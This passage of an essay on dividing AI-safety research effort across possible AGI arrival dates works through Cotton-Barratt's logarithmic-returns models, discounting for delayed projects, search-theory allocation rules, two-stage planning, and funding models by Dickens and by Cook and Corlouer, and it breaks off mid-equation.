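In 2015, nearly everyone who thought about the question expected AGI to take more than twenty years. Cotton-Barratt still argued for work aimed at early AGI, because if AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's contribution will make up a larger share of the total. Whether this outweighs the lower probability of early AGI depends on how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows.

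#### Logarithmic returns

Suppose a problem has a fixed difficulty of D researcher-years, meaning that people solve it once their total effort reaches D. Suppose also that nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests a test for this degree of ignorance: you shouldn't be able to name any tenfold range that has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

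A simple way to represent such ignorance is to give every tenfold range the same probability, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that a total effort of r solves the problem is then

P(solved by r) = ln(r/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose D lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance of falling in each of the four tenfold ranges. A total of 1,000 researcher-years then has a 50% chance of success, and 10,000 has a 75% chance. Each doubling of effort adds 7.5 percentage points, a pattern known as logarithmic returns.

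The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve:

marginal chance of success = 1 / (r × ln(y/x))

With a total of 1,000 researcher-years, one more adds about 0.011 percentage points, and with 10,000 it adds a tenth as much. The r in this formula is all the work people will have done by the deadline, including work they haven't started yet. An extra researcher-year changes the outcome only if everyone else's total would have stopped less than one researcher-year short of D, and this is less likely when the total is larger.

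Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends the argument to whole fields. It assumes that a field contains many separate problems, with about the same number at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. Solving ten problems of difficulty 100 then takes ten times as much effort as solving ten of difficulty 10, for the same benefit, so returns are again roughly logarithmic.

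He checked this with a simple model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them at once. Between 200 and 1,000 units of effort, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, close to the fifth that the rule predicts. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because few problems were left. The rule is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others.

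For AI safety, the most serious objection is about the lower limit, x. The formula gives more weight to early deadlines because it includes the possibility that the problem is easy. If making AGI safe certainly takes 5,000 researcher-years of groundwork, and AGI arrives after 3,000, one more year of work on the problem achieves nothing. People who are sure the problem is very hard therefore have good reason to reject the conclusion that early scenarios deserve extra work, though they could still favour work that delays AGI.

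#### The model of direct work

Cotton-Barratt compares a little extra work on S, the case where AGI arrives soon, with a little extra work on L, the case where it arrives later. "Soon" means within 20 years of 2015, and "later" means 20 to 70 years after 2015. The value of extra work on either case, v, is the probability of facing it, p, times the chance that the extra work solves it, m:

v = p × m

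Under logarithmic returns, m is proportional to 1/r. He also multiplies by a relevance factor, n, to allow for nearsightedness. That makes m proportional to n/r, and the comparison becomes

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The ln(y/x) term has dropped out. It would matter only if difficulty were much more uncertain in one case than in the other, and even if the uncertainty spanned six orders of magnitude in one case and three in the other, the answer would change by only a factor of two.

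Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied the estimates. Their median odds of AGI arriving soon, against later, were 0.22. They thought present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive 10 times as much work in total. So

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3

An extra unit of direct work was worth about three times as much when aimed at early AGI, even though early AGI was four to five times less likely. With the other two medians held fixed, work on the early case would have had the higher expected value at any odds above 1 in 15.

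The respondents disagreed a great deal, however.

| Input | Median | Range of answers | Result with the other inputs at their medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of soon against later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 | 2.6–26 |
| Relevance of present work, soon against later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 | 1.1–6.6 |
| Total effort, later against soon | 10 | 1.4–30 | 0.46–9.9 |

Multiplying all the lowest answers gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.12, which favours later AGI by eight to one. Multiplying all the highest gives 1.7 × 3 × 30 = 153, which favours early AGI by more than a hundred to one. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but the inputs clearly don't settle the question. The table shows that the disagreement about total effort matters most, because an estimate below about 3 reverses the result, and no other input can do so on its own.

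The shape of the returns matters just as much, and Cotton-Barratt warns that the result depends heavily on the assumption that they are logarithmic. If marginal value fell with the square root of total effort, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2 and the result would be 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1, a tie.

#### The model of growth

The first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that effort on each case grows exponentially from the effort people have already put in.

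Let h be all the work done on a case so far, and g its growth rate. After t years the total is h × e^(gt). One extra unit today turns this into (h + 1) × e^(gt), so the total is larger by a fraction 1/h at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, the gain is proportional to

ln((h + 1)/h) ≈ 1/h

The date t has disappeared. A 1% increase in the field's size is worth the same whether AGI arrives in ten years or fifty, provided that growth continues until then. The comparison is now

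v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median respondent estimated that people had done three times as much work on the later case, which gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work that grows the field was therefore worth about one and a half times as much when aimed at later AGI. The most extreme answers give ratios of 0.17 and 17.

This model overstates the case for work on later AGI, since no field grows exponentially for fifty years. The first model overstates the case for work on early AGI because it ignores growth altogether. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between them and concludes that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other. If so, an unusually good opportunity for one kind of work should beat a typical opportunity for the other. He also concludes that work on later AGI is useful mainly for attracting more work, so people should design it for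 that purpose.

#### What has changed since 2015

Because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until 2035, his figure of 3.3 doesn't support work aimed at 2027–2029 in particular.

The odds of early AGI have also risen since 2015. The expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute is cautious by the standards of 2026, but its forecasts imply about a 33% chance of AGI within 20 years and about 45% in the 50 years after that. (The first figure is a linear interpolation between the panel's dates of 2039 and 2050.) The odds are therefore about 0.7, three times the 2015 median. With the other inputs unchanged, the direct model would give about 11 and the growth model about 2, both in favour of early AGI.

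But the other inputs have surely changed too. In 2015, work on early AGI was so unusual that, when Cotton-Barratt announced his results in *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked what it would look like. His suggestions included studying the most plausible designs for AI, ways to contain it, and data sets of human values. By 2026, much safety research was about AI systems that companies were already selling. If people have now done three times as much work on early AGI as on later AGI, instead of the reverse, the growth model gives 0.7 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23, which favours later AGI by about four to one. The models are still a good way to organise the question, but they need new inputs.

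### The discount for delay

Some projects produce nothing until they are finished. If such a project takes d years, and is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives after that, its expected value is

EV = V × P(T > d) = V × (1 − F(d))

where V is its value if it finishes in time, T is the time until AGI and F is the cumulative curve. The project keeps only the share of its value that corresponds to AGI taking longer than d years.

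Ord's book, which needs five years and keeps 80% of its value, would have to be 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as good to match a project with immediate benefits. That is a modest requirement, and Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time.

The same book looks much worse under shorter forecasts. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated a 60% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought were too confident. Linear interpolation between his own two estimates gives about 68% by January 2032, five years after our group makes its choice.

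Someone who agrees with the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues might put 85% on transformative AI by January 2032 if nobody slows development. (The 85% is our own illustration.)

| Forecast | Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the book keeps | How much better than immediate work it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Running credences | 45% | 55% | 1.8 times |
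| Halstead, August 2026 (automated coder) | 68% | 32% | 3.1 times |
| Very short, no slowdown | 85% | 15% | 6.7 times |

Halstead's row understates the book's value, because a book could still do some good between the automation of coding and transformative AI. The last row also does so, because it leaves out the chance of a slowdown. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough for the book to have its effect, the book keeps 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 1 ≈ 0.40 of its value, and about three quarters of that comes from the slowdown. An author with very short timelines might therefore still write a book, but it should be one that people would need during a slowdown, perhaps on how to use the extra time.

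The formula overvalues projects that are worthless if AGI never arrives. On the running credences, the book keeps 55% of its value, but that figure includes any probability of "never" in the long window. If that probability is 0.10 and the book is useful only if AGI arrives, the share falls to 45%. The formula also assumes that the author finishes on time. If the book takes seven years instead of five, it keeps 45% of its value even with the probability of "never" included.

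Programme B's impacts already account for the years before the agenda is ready, which is why its impact in the short window is only 2. Multiplying its expected value of 5.35 by the chance that it finishes in time would count the same delay twice.

### Errors in the calculation

Averaging ratios can make either side of a comparison look better. Suppose two views of the world are equally likely. On the first, work on early AGI is worth 10 and work on later AGI is worth 1. On the second, the values are swapped. The ratio of early to later is 10 on the first view and 0.1 on the second, which averages to 5.05, so early work seems about five times as good. But the ratio of later to early also averages to 5.05. The right method is to average each value first and then divide, which gives 5.5 ÷ 5.5 = 1.

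The estimates from Cotton-Barratt's five respondents show how much the averaging method can matter. They estimated that the later case would receive 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30 times as much effort. The average is 13.3, but averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result gives 4.6. The direct model gives 4.4 with the first figure and 1.5 with the second. Cotton-Barratt uses medians, which avoid this inconsistency because the middle estimate stays in the middle when the ratios are inverted. He notes that the correct input would be the ratio between the two cases' averages of 1/r, where r is total effort. Uncertainty about r makes the average of 1/r larger than people expect. If r is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average of 1/r is about three times as large as 1 divided by the average r.

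Judging each plan only by the world in which it succeeds also gives the wrong ranking. The best result is 12 for C, 10 for A and 9 for B, which exactly reverses their order by expected value. Delaney's suggestion of acting on "30th percentile timelines" has a milder version of this problem. On the running credences, the 30th percentile falls in mid-2029, and a group that planned only for that date would prefer A to B by 10 to 2. Delaney calls his treatment very simplistic and agrees that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

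A subtler form of this error is to weight each window by its probability given that things go well, when the group needs to know where its work would change the outcome. It starts from "playing to your outs", a poker term for playing as if the card you need will come. Delaney describes the argument that if disaster is very likely, people should invest in longer timelines, since those are the worlds where they have a real chance. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster is 5% in the short window, 20% in the medium one and 40% in the long one. Multiplying these chances by the credences and rescaling gives probabilities, given that things go well, of about 8%, 34% and 58%. If the group uses these as weights, C beats A by about three to one.

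One version of the argument is sound. If work improves the odds of success by a fixed percentage, its effect on the probability of success, P, is proportional to P × (1 − P). With P at 0.05 in the short window and 0.40 in the long one, that product is about 0.05 and 0.24, so the same work does about five times as much good in the long window. This difference belongs in the impact column, and the credences stay at 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The formula would favour the short window by about the same factor if success were 60% likely there and 95% likely in the long one.

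Neglectedness is easy to count twice because it appears under several names. A standard method in effective altruism, set out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness to get the value of extra resources. The 1/r in Cotton-Barratt's direct model is neglectedness, and neglectedness is also one of the two reasons *Timelines to what?* gives for its multiplier of 3, so applying both counts the scarcity of early work twice. Similarly, if the group gave A a 10 in the running table partly because few others will have time to prepare for early AGI, it can't then triple that 10 for neglectedness. Doing so would raise A's expected value from 5.2 to 12.2 and wrongly settle the comparison in A's favor.

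Ignoring transfer undervalues some programmes more than others. If we count each programme's value only in the window where it does best, A is worth 3.5, B is worth 3.15 and C is worth 3.6, so B drops from first place to last. Its estimated value falls by 41%, compared with 33% for A and 28% for C, because B is aimed at the middle window but also does some good in the short and long windows.

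## Dividing effort between the windows

The safety field is large enough to run many programmes at once, so it has to decide how much effort to give each arrival window. Our group is a small part of the field, and the best use of its time depends on what everyone else will do.

### When to split and when to concentrate

If returns are constant, so that the hundredth researcher-year on a programme does as much good as the first, all the effort should go to the programme with the highest expected value. In the last comparison that was the six-year agenda, at 5.35. Moving half the staff to testing, at 5.2, would lower the average to 5.275. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive isn't a reason to spread the work out in this case, because the expected values already account for it.

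Returns usually diminish, because people take the best opportunities first. The programme where the first researcher-year does the most good may not be the best place for the twentieth. The group should then keep moving effort to the programme where the next researcher-year does more good, until the marginal values are equal. A programme should get no effort if even its first researcher-year is worth less than that common value.

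This problem is older than AI safety. During the Second World War, a US Navy research group wanted an efficient way to find hostile submarines, and its work grew into a branch of mathematics called optimal search theory. Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1953) studied how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) derived a general condition for the best division, which holds for any relation between effort and the chance of success.

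*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives a simple case. A lost object is in one of two areas, and searching the right area with effort y finds it with probability 1 − e^(−y). Suppose the object has a 2/3 chance of being in the first area. After effort y there, more searching raises the chance of finding the object by (2/3)e^(−y) per unit of effort, while the first bit of searching in the second area raises it by 1/3 per unit. These rates are equal when y = ln 2, or about 0.69, so searchers should put the first 0.69 units into the first area and split any further effort evenly. With 2 units in total, the areas get 1.35 and 0.65. So even with diminishing returns, it may be best to put a small amount of effort entirely into one area.

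Arrival windows are like the areas, and credences are like the chances of finding the object in each. Computed plans have worked well in real searches. According to INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), American patrol aircraft were about twice as likely to find a submarine with computed plans as with plans made by hand. But while navies can test their sensors, nobody can test how the chance of preventing an AI catastrophe rises with effort.

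Returns can also be S-shaped, where a project brings little benefit until it reaches a certain size, then improves rapidly, then levels off. Suppose that testing, the agenda and training each need six people before they produce anything useful. If the group has twelve people, three teams of four would achieve nothing, while two teams of six would give it two working programmes. Comparing marginal values fails here, because moving one person between teams of four makes no difference. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort* notes that the familiar method of putting each additional unit of effort where it adds the most applies when every activity has diminishing returns. With S-shaped returns, the group has to compare whole projects at a workable size.

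A manager can roughly tell which case applies by estimating how much output a programme would lose if one person left. If the loss is about one person's average share, returns are roughly constant. If it is much smaller, returns are diminishing. If it is much larger, the programme is near its minimum size, and the manager should either keep it whole or close it.

Minimum sizes matter more for single projects than for whole windows, where returns to effort are roughly logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt argued. It therefore makes sense to consider minimum sizes when designing projects and to assume logarithmic returns when dividing effort between windows.

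### The rule for logarithmic returns

In Cotton-Barratt's model of direct work, where p is credence, r is total effort and n is relevance (how much one unit of our work adds to r), the value of one more unit is proportional to

p × n / r

At the best division, this has the same value, λ, in every window that receives some of our effort. Rearranging gives

r = p × n / λ

Since λ is the same for all these windows, total effort in each should be proportional to credence times relevance. Success may also be worth more in some windows than in others. Someone who accepts Taylor's estimate that the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027 would multiply p × n for the medium window by 1.29.

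Relevance affects the division only when our work is more or less relevant than other people's. If everyone's work on the long window is half as relevant, the total relevant work also halves, so n / r stays the same and the division depends only on credence. But if our work in 2027 is half as relevant as the work others will do in 2035, the long window's share falls.

The rule gives the ideal total for each window, but our group controls only its own part of it. If other people have already put more than the ideal share into a window, we can't take any out, so we add nothing. We then divide the remaining effort among the other windows by the same rule, and repeat this if another window is above its new share.

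### Counting present effort

Suppose that other people currently supply 60 units of work aimed at the short window, 30 at the medium and 10 at the long. Our group has 20 units to add, and its work is equally relevant to all three. (These quantities are invented.)

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Others' present effort | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Value of the next unit (p / r) | 0.0058 | 0.0117 | 0.0300 |
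| Ideal share of all 120 units | 42 | 42 | 36 |
| Our 20 units | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Resulting total | 60 | 32 | 28 |

The short window already has more than its 42 units, so it gets none of our 20. Adding our 20 to what the medium and long windows already have gives 60 units. Dividing these in the ratio 0.35 to 0.30 gives totals of about 32 for the medium window and 28 for the long one, so we add 2 units to the medium window and 18 to the long one.

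Dividing our own 20 units by credence, as 7, 7 and 6, would achieve 24% less than the best division because it doesn't account for what others are doing. Putting all 20 into the long window would achieve less than 1% below the best division, so the group could move the medium window's 2 units to the long window if splitting the effort would be a nuisance.

### Counting effort by each deadline

This calculation uses the wrong total for direct work, because r includes all the work people will do before the deadline, and most of the work on the long window hasn't started yet. Suppose others do 60 units of work on the short window by its deadline. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, many of them move on to later problems and newcomers join, so the medium window eventually gets 130 units and the long one 310.

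| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Others' effort by the deadline | 60 | 130 | 310 |
| Value of the next unit (p / r) | 0.0058 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 |
| Ideal share of all 520 units | 182 | 182 | 156 |
| Our 20 units | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting total | 80 | 130 | 310 |

All 20 units now go to the short window. The medium window gets none, even though it is below its ideal share of 182, because the long window has 310 of the 520 units. That leaves 210 for the other two, or 105 each, and the medium window already has 130. The short window could take 70 units before the next unit would be worth as much in the medium window.

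Sea rescuers face a similar choice when they don't know whether a missing person is in the water or on a raft. INFORMS explains that looking for a raft first would probably give the best chance of finding the person, but looking in the water first gives a better chance of finding them alive. Someone on a raft can wait for a later search. Similarly, people can still work on the long window in 2032, when it will be too late to help with an arrival in 2028.

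This result doesn't depend much on returns being logarithmic. The short window has the least total effort and no other window has a higher credence, so it ranks first whenever returns diminish along the same curve in every window.

#### What would weaken the result

Delay is the biggest practical threat to the argument for the short window. If only half of our work on that window would be ready in time, the value of the next unit of work there falls from 0.0058 to 0.0029, just above the medium window's 0.0027. The argument is therefore much stronger for people who can start at once than for a team that needs a year to hire and train.

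Others may also do less than we expect. A collapse in funding, like the one that followed FTX's bankruptcy, could leave the later windows with too little work. We should move some of our units to the medium window if others will do fewer than 80 units there, rather than the 130 we assumed, or to the long window if they will do fewer than about 69, rather than 310. The long window's threshold is less than a quarter of the total we assumed, so a modest error in that total wouldn't change our allocation. Uncertainty about it wouldn't either. If the total is equally likely to be 100 or 520 units, the next unit there is worth 0.0018, still less than a third of its value in the short window.

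The result would be quite different for work that grows the field. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, each extra unit is worth p / h, where h is the work done so far, so the relevant count is present effort. If h is in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10 across the short, medium and long windows, the group should spend most of its recruiting effort on the long window. This fits the running example, where testing is direct work for the short window and training builds a field for the long one.

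#### Combining forecasters before dividing

A group that trusts several forecasters should average their credences before dividing the effort, because averaging the forecasters' separate plans can give a different result. With Kokotajlo's credences from early 2026 (0.40 short, 0.36 medium and 0.24 long), the best plan puts all 20 units of effort into the short window. With Ord's (0.15, 0.30 and 0.55), it puts 10 into the short window and 10 into the medium. Averaging those two plans gives 15 units to the short window and 5 to the medium. But averaging the credences gives 0.275, 0.33 and 0.395, and the best plan for those still puts all 20 into the short window.

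The plan made from the group's averaged credences is at least as good, judged by those credences, as the averaged plan. Hong shows that the averaged plan can still turn out better, depending on where the lost object really is. For example, the 15 and 5 plan would turn out better if AGI arrived in the medium window. But a group can't know in advance when AGI will arrive, so this is no reason to prefer averaging plans.

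### One person and a whole community

One person's work is such a small share of the field's that it hardly changes the marginal value of further work in any window. A researcher-year added to 60 others lowers the value of the next one by less than 2%. Individuals should therefore concentrate on the best window for them, even though the field should diversify. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reaches the same conclusion. Governments and the safety community, rather than each individual, are responsible for making sure that somebody is working on each plausible timeframe.

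Differences in skill strengthen the case for specialising. Suppose that in a year Ana can do 3 units of testing or 1 of training, and Ben can do 1 of testing or 3 of training. If each splits the year equally, together they produce 2 units of testing and 2 of training. If each does only what they are better at, they produce 3 of each, so the community gets more of both kinds of work even though neither person does both.

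People should also consider where more work is needed, by multiplying what they would produce in each window by the value of the next unit of work there. In the count of effort by each deadline, that value is 2.2 times as high in the short window as in the medium one, and 6 times as high as in the long one. Someone who would produce more than 2.2 times as much in the medium window as in the short one, or more than 6 times as much in the long one, should therefore work there. The July interview describes hypothetical long projects with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative, and a person who really has such a project would exceed either threshold. Our 20 units all went to the short window only because we assumed that the group was equally good at everything.

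A large funder is in a different position because its money changes the totals. If it pays for 200 units of work, the best division is 135 for the short window, 65 for the medium and none for the long, which brings the short and medium windows to 195 units each. *Broad timelines* therefore tells funders, career advisers and movement builders to think about how effort is divided across the whole portfolio.

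Many small groups acting separately can put too much effort into one window, a mistake the funder would avoid. Suppose ten groups like ours each have 20 units, see the same figures, and choose the short window without talking to one another. The short window ends up with 260 units, and the next unit there is worth only half as much as in the medium window. Each group's calculation was correct for one group acting alone. They could avoid the problem by announcing their plans, or by choosing one after another and updating the totals each time. Failing that, each could choose the short window with probability about two thirds and the medium window otherwise.

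### What risk aversion would add

Risk aversion is another reason for a mix, in addition to diminishing returns and differences between people. Someone who is risk-averse would give up some expected value to avoid a very bad result.

Suppose returns are constant and the group values the square root of the good it does, so that going from 0 to 4 matters as much as going from 4 to 16. If it puts everyone on the agenda, each researcher-year does 2, 9 or 5 units of good, depending on the window. If it splits its researchers evenly between testing and the agenda, the average is 6, 6.5 or 3. The even split has a slightly lower expected value, 5.275 against 5.35, but a higher average square root, 2.27 against 2.22, so the risk-averse group prefers it.

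A group that wants to prevent a catastrophe seems to have little reason to be risk-averse about its own contribution. If the units measure reductions in the chance of catastrophe, a group that accepts fewer of them on average in exchange for steadier results leaves the world in slightly more danger. The interview with Ord makes the related point that people might feel like a "chump" if AGI arrived and made years of their work useless, but this wouldn't mean their decision was wrong. Even without risk aversion, logarithmic returns guard against leaving any window empty, because the value of the next unit becomes very large as total effort in that window approaches zero.

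Some worries that sound like risk aversion are about expected value. Cotton-Barratt points out that if work on early AGI grows large and seems to express confidence that AGI is coming soon, the field may look silly when it doesn't come, which could make it harder to get attention for later AGI. A group that takes this seriously should lower its estimate of the long-window impact of very public short-window work and then calculate as before.

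### Data on the present distribution

There seem to be no published data on how many safety researchers or how much funding is aimed at each arrival window. Surveys of when people expect AGI don't show which window their work is meant for. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may still test current models because that is where the jobs are.

The best available evidence on how effort is currently divided is people's impressions. In *Broad timelines*, Ord says he thinks professionals working on AI risk already hedge strongly against early AGI and may even be betting on it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know about all the work being done. He sees many more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones. Pleas are a poor measure of effort, since people may plead for work they think is missing.

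In 2015, Cotton-Barratt tried to work out whether people would, if nobody corrected them, put too much or too little effort into preparing for early AGI. People prefer problems that are close and concrete, which would draw too many towards early AGI. But they also fear embarrassment, and if early AGI has a 1% chance, most people who spend twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted their time. He guessed that the fear of embarrassment was stronger. That fear is probably much weaker now that leaders of AI companies predict AGI within a few years, so his guess is a poor guide to 2026.

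A useful survey would ask each organisation how many people work on each project and for the project's useful period. It would have to divide projects that help in several windows, or count them in each, and it would need forecasts of future work as well as present staff numbers. It wouldn't have to be very accurate. Our example assumes that others will do 60 units of work in the short window by its deadline, but all 20 units should still go there as long as others will do no more than 110.

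## Planning the sequence of work over time

With the invented figures for other people's effort, all of the group's direct work in 2027 went to the short window. If there is still no AGI in January 2030, that window will have closed and the group will need other work. It should choose that work, at least provisionally, in 2027, because what it does in the first three years affects what it can do afterwards.

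### When a schedule needs revising

A plan for 2030 matters only if AGI has not arrived by then. If AGI arrives in 2028, nobody will carry out the plan. So when the group compares plans for the 2030s, it can ignore short timelines.

Suppose that in January 2027 the group schedules its work for each later year, on the condition that AGI hasn't arrived by then. By January 2030 there is still no AGI, and the group has learned nothing else important. By the conditioning rule, the medium and long credences rise in proportion, to 0.54 and 0.46. The expected value of every plan for the remaining years rises by the same factor, so the plan that ranked first in 2027 still ranks first. A well-made schedule already allows for AGI not having arrived, so the group has no reason to revise it on that basis alone.

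This remains true if three years without AGI make the group trust slow models of AI progress more than fast ones. The 2027 credences were an average over those models, and the fast models had put more of their probability on those three years, so the original credences already accounted for this shift in trust.

A group can change its work and still follow its schedule. For example, a group that planned to test models until the end of 2029 and then train people would still be on schedule if it switched in January 2030.

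Other evidence can change the ranking of the remaining plans. For example, the trend in AI's abilities might stall, or governments might agree on a long pause. The group can make its plan contingent by deciding in advance what it would do in such cases. Valentine's proposal to reconsider in 2028 if the situation still feels the same mixes the absence of AGI with a lack of progress towards it. A schedule can allow for the absence of AGI in 2028, but flat progress until then would surprise most forecasters and be a good reason to revise the plan.

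### Working backwards through two stages

The group has one decision to make in 2027 and another in 2030. It is easiest to analyze the 2030 decision first, because the value of the 2027 decision depends on what comes after it.

Suppose work started in 2030 can aim at either the medium or the long window, the two that remain. A researcher-year aimed at the medium window is worth 8 if AGI arrives in 2030–2036 and 3 if it arrives later. A researcher-year aimed at the long window is worth 2 if AGI arrives in 2030–2036 and 11 if it arrives later.

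| Work started in 2030 | Medium | Long | Value by today's credences | Value by the credences of January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the medium window | 8 | 3 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Aimed at the long window | 2 | 11 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

Work aimed at the long window comes out ahead under both sets of credences. Today's figures are lower because they include the 35% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, in which case the second stage never happens. These are the figures to add to the value of the first stage, because the group makes the first-stage choice in 2027.

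For the first stage, testing (A) is worth 5.2 and the six-year agenda (B) is worth 5.35, as before. The value of field-building (C) must be corrected because its earlier impacts of 0, 4 and 12 included the work its recruits would do later, and adding a second stage would count that work twice. Without that later work, C's impacts are 0, 1 and 3, worth 0.35 + 0.90 = 1.25. C mainly multiplies the value of the second stage by some factor k.

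| First stage | Value of first stage | Value of second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: testing | 5.2 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| B: six-year agenda | 5.35 | 4.0 | 9.35 |
| C: field-building | 1.25 | 4.0 × k | 1.25 + 4k |

C beats A when k is above 1.99, and it beats B when 1.25 + 4k is more than 9.35, so k must be above 2.03 for C to beat both. Starting with field-building is therefore best only if it at least roughly doubles the value of second-stage work.

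The total for B assumes that someone else finishes the agenda, which won't be ready until 2033. If the group has to finish it itself, it can't move everyone to new work in 2030, and A's total becomes the one to beat. The threshold for k hardly changes.

Training doubles the second stage's output only if each researcher-year spent on it adds about one researcher-year of equally good work that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a year of training brings in one person, who works for three years at half the productivity of an experienced researcher. That adds 1.5 researcher-years, well above the threshold. But if there is a 50% chance that this person would have joined the field anyway, the expected gain falls to 0.75, and C loses. C's old impacts imply 0.94, which is why it narrowly came last in the earlier comparison. Ord's guess about early recruiting, a hundred hours of later work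 for each hour, is far above the threshold, but he was thinking of a younger movement with more time to grow.

Working backwards matters most when the first stage changes which second stage is best. Suppose that what the group learns from three years of testing makes its medium-window work 20% more valuable. That work is then worth 3.7 × 1.2 = 4.4, more than the 4.0 for long-window work. Testing followed by medium-window work is now worth 9.6 in total, more than the agenda. A group that chose its second stage without considering the first would have missed this combination.

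#### What a contingent plan adds

By January 2030 the group will know more than it does now. Write m for its credence in the medium window at that point, given no AGI so far. Medium-window work beats long-window work when

8m + 3(1 − m) > 2m + 11(1 − m)

which simplifies to m > 8/14, or about 57%. The expected value of m is 54%, so fairly weak evidence could reverse the choice. A result only 1.14 times as likely if AGI arrives in the medium window as in the long one would be enough. But near the threshold the two options are almost equally good, and picking the wrong one costs little.

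Strong evidence matters more. Suppose that by 2030, news about AI progress is equally likely to have raised m to 74% or lowered it to 34%. If the group commits now to long-window work, the second stage is worth 4.0 by today's credences. If it instead plans to aim at the medium window if m has risen and the long window if it has fallen, the second stage is worth about 4.8, a 19% gain that comes just from deciding later.

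Flexibility also helps field-building. With a second stage worth 4.8, C beats B once k passes 1.86 instead of 2.03, because recruits can go wherever they seem most useful after the news arrives. This works only if their training is general enough. Recruits taught to test only one kind of model would have to start again.

### Dickens's model of spending

The published models in this area are mostly about money. They have the same structure as the two-stage example but many more decision points, and money, unlike hours of work, grows if it isn't spent.

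In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens wanted to know whether mathematics supports the intuition that short timelines mean faster spending. In his model, donors start with a fixed amount of capital and decide once per decade how much to spend on safety research, investing the rest. AGI is safe if total research by the time it arrives reaches some unknown requirement. If it is safe, the donors get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital, and if not, everyone dies and they get nothing. In outline, they maximise

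Σ (chance that AGI arrives in a decade) × (chance that research is sufficient by then) × ln(remaining capital)

Both the arrival date and the amount of research required follow log-normal distributions, so either could be several times larger than the median.

| Median wait for AGI | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Until about 2050 | Rises to a peak of about 3% a year |
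| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The intuition holds, but even with a ten-year median, donors never spend more than 5% a year. They also spend more slowly if the median date passes without AGI, which makes sense because a log-normal forecast then implies a longer wait.

One reason for the low rates is that donors in this model value the money they have left. In an earlier version, leftover capital had no value and the optimal spending rate was much higher, sometimes all of the capital at once. If money will be nearly useless after AGI, 5% is therefore too low. The model also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. This makes waiting look better than it is, since new research groups take years to build.

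In response to a reader's question, Dickens reran the model for labour, which is closer to our group's problem. People can't save an hour of work for later, but they can spend it on recruiting. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need, that recruiting returned 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. In the resulting plan, all labour goes to recruiting until 2050, and then about 30% of each decade's labour goes to research. That plan doesn't suit anyone who thinks AGI before 2030 is a substantial possibility. It also relies on 20% growth continuing for decades, and Dickens wasn't sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

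### Cook and Corlouer's model

In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer published a more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and chooses how fast to spend it, aiming to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. A simplified version has only one kind of spending:

dM/dt = r × M − x

dR/dt = x^η

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (R − R₀)))

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) dt

M is the funder's money, which grows at the interest rate r and shrinks by the amount spent, x. R is the stock of research. The exponent η is below 1, so spending has diminishing returns within each year. With η at 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces only 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as much research, which is a reason to spread spending over many years.

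Q is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time t. It is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the amount of research, steepest at R₀, and a larger l makes it steeper. U is the overall chance of success, calculated as an expected value with p(t) as the credences and every moment as a separate arrival window.

#### The full equations

The full model splits spending into research, x, and influence over AI developers, y:

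dM/dt = r(t) × M − x − y

dR/dt = x^η₁ × R^α₁ + λ₁ × R

dI/dt = y^η₂ × I^α₂ × c(t) + λ₂ × I

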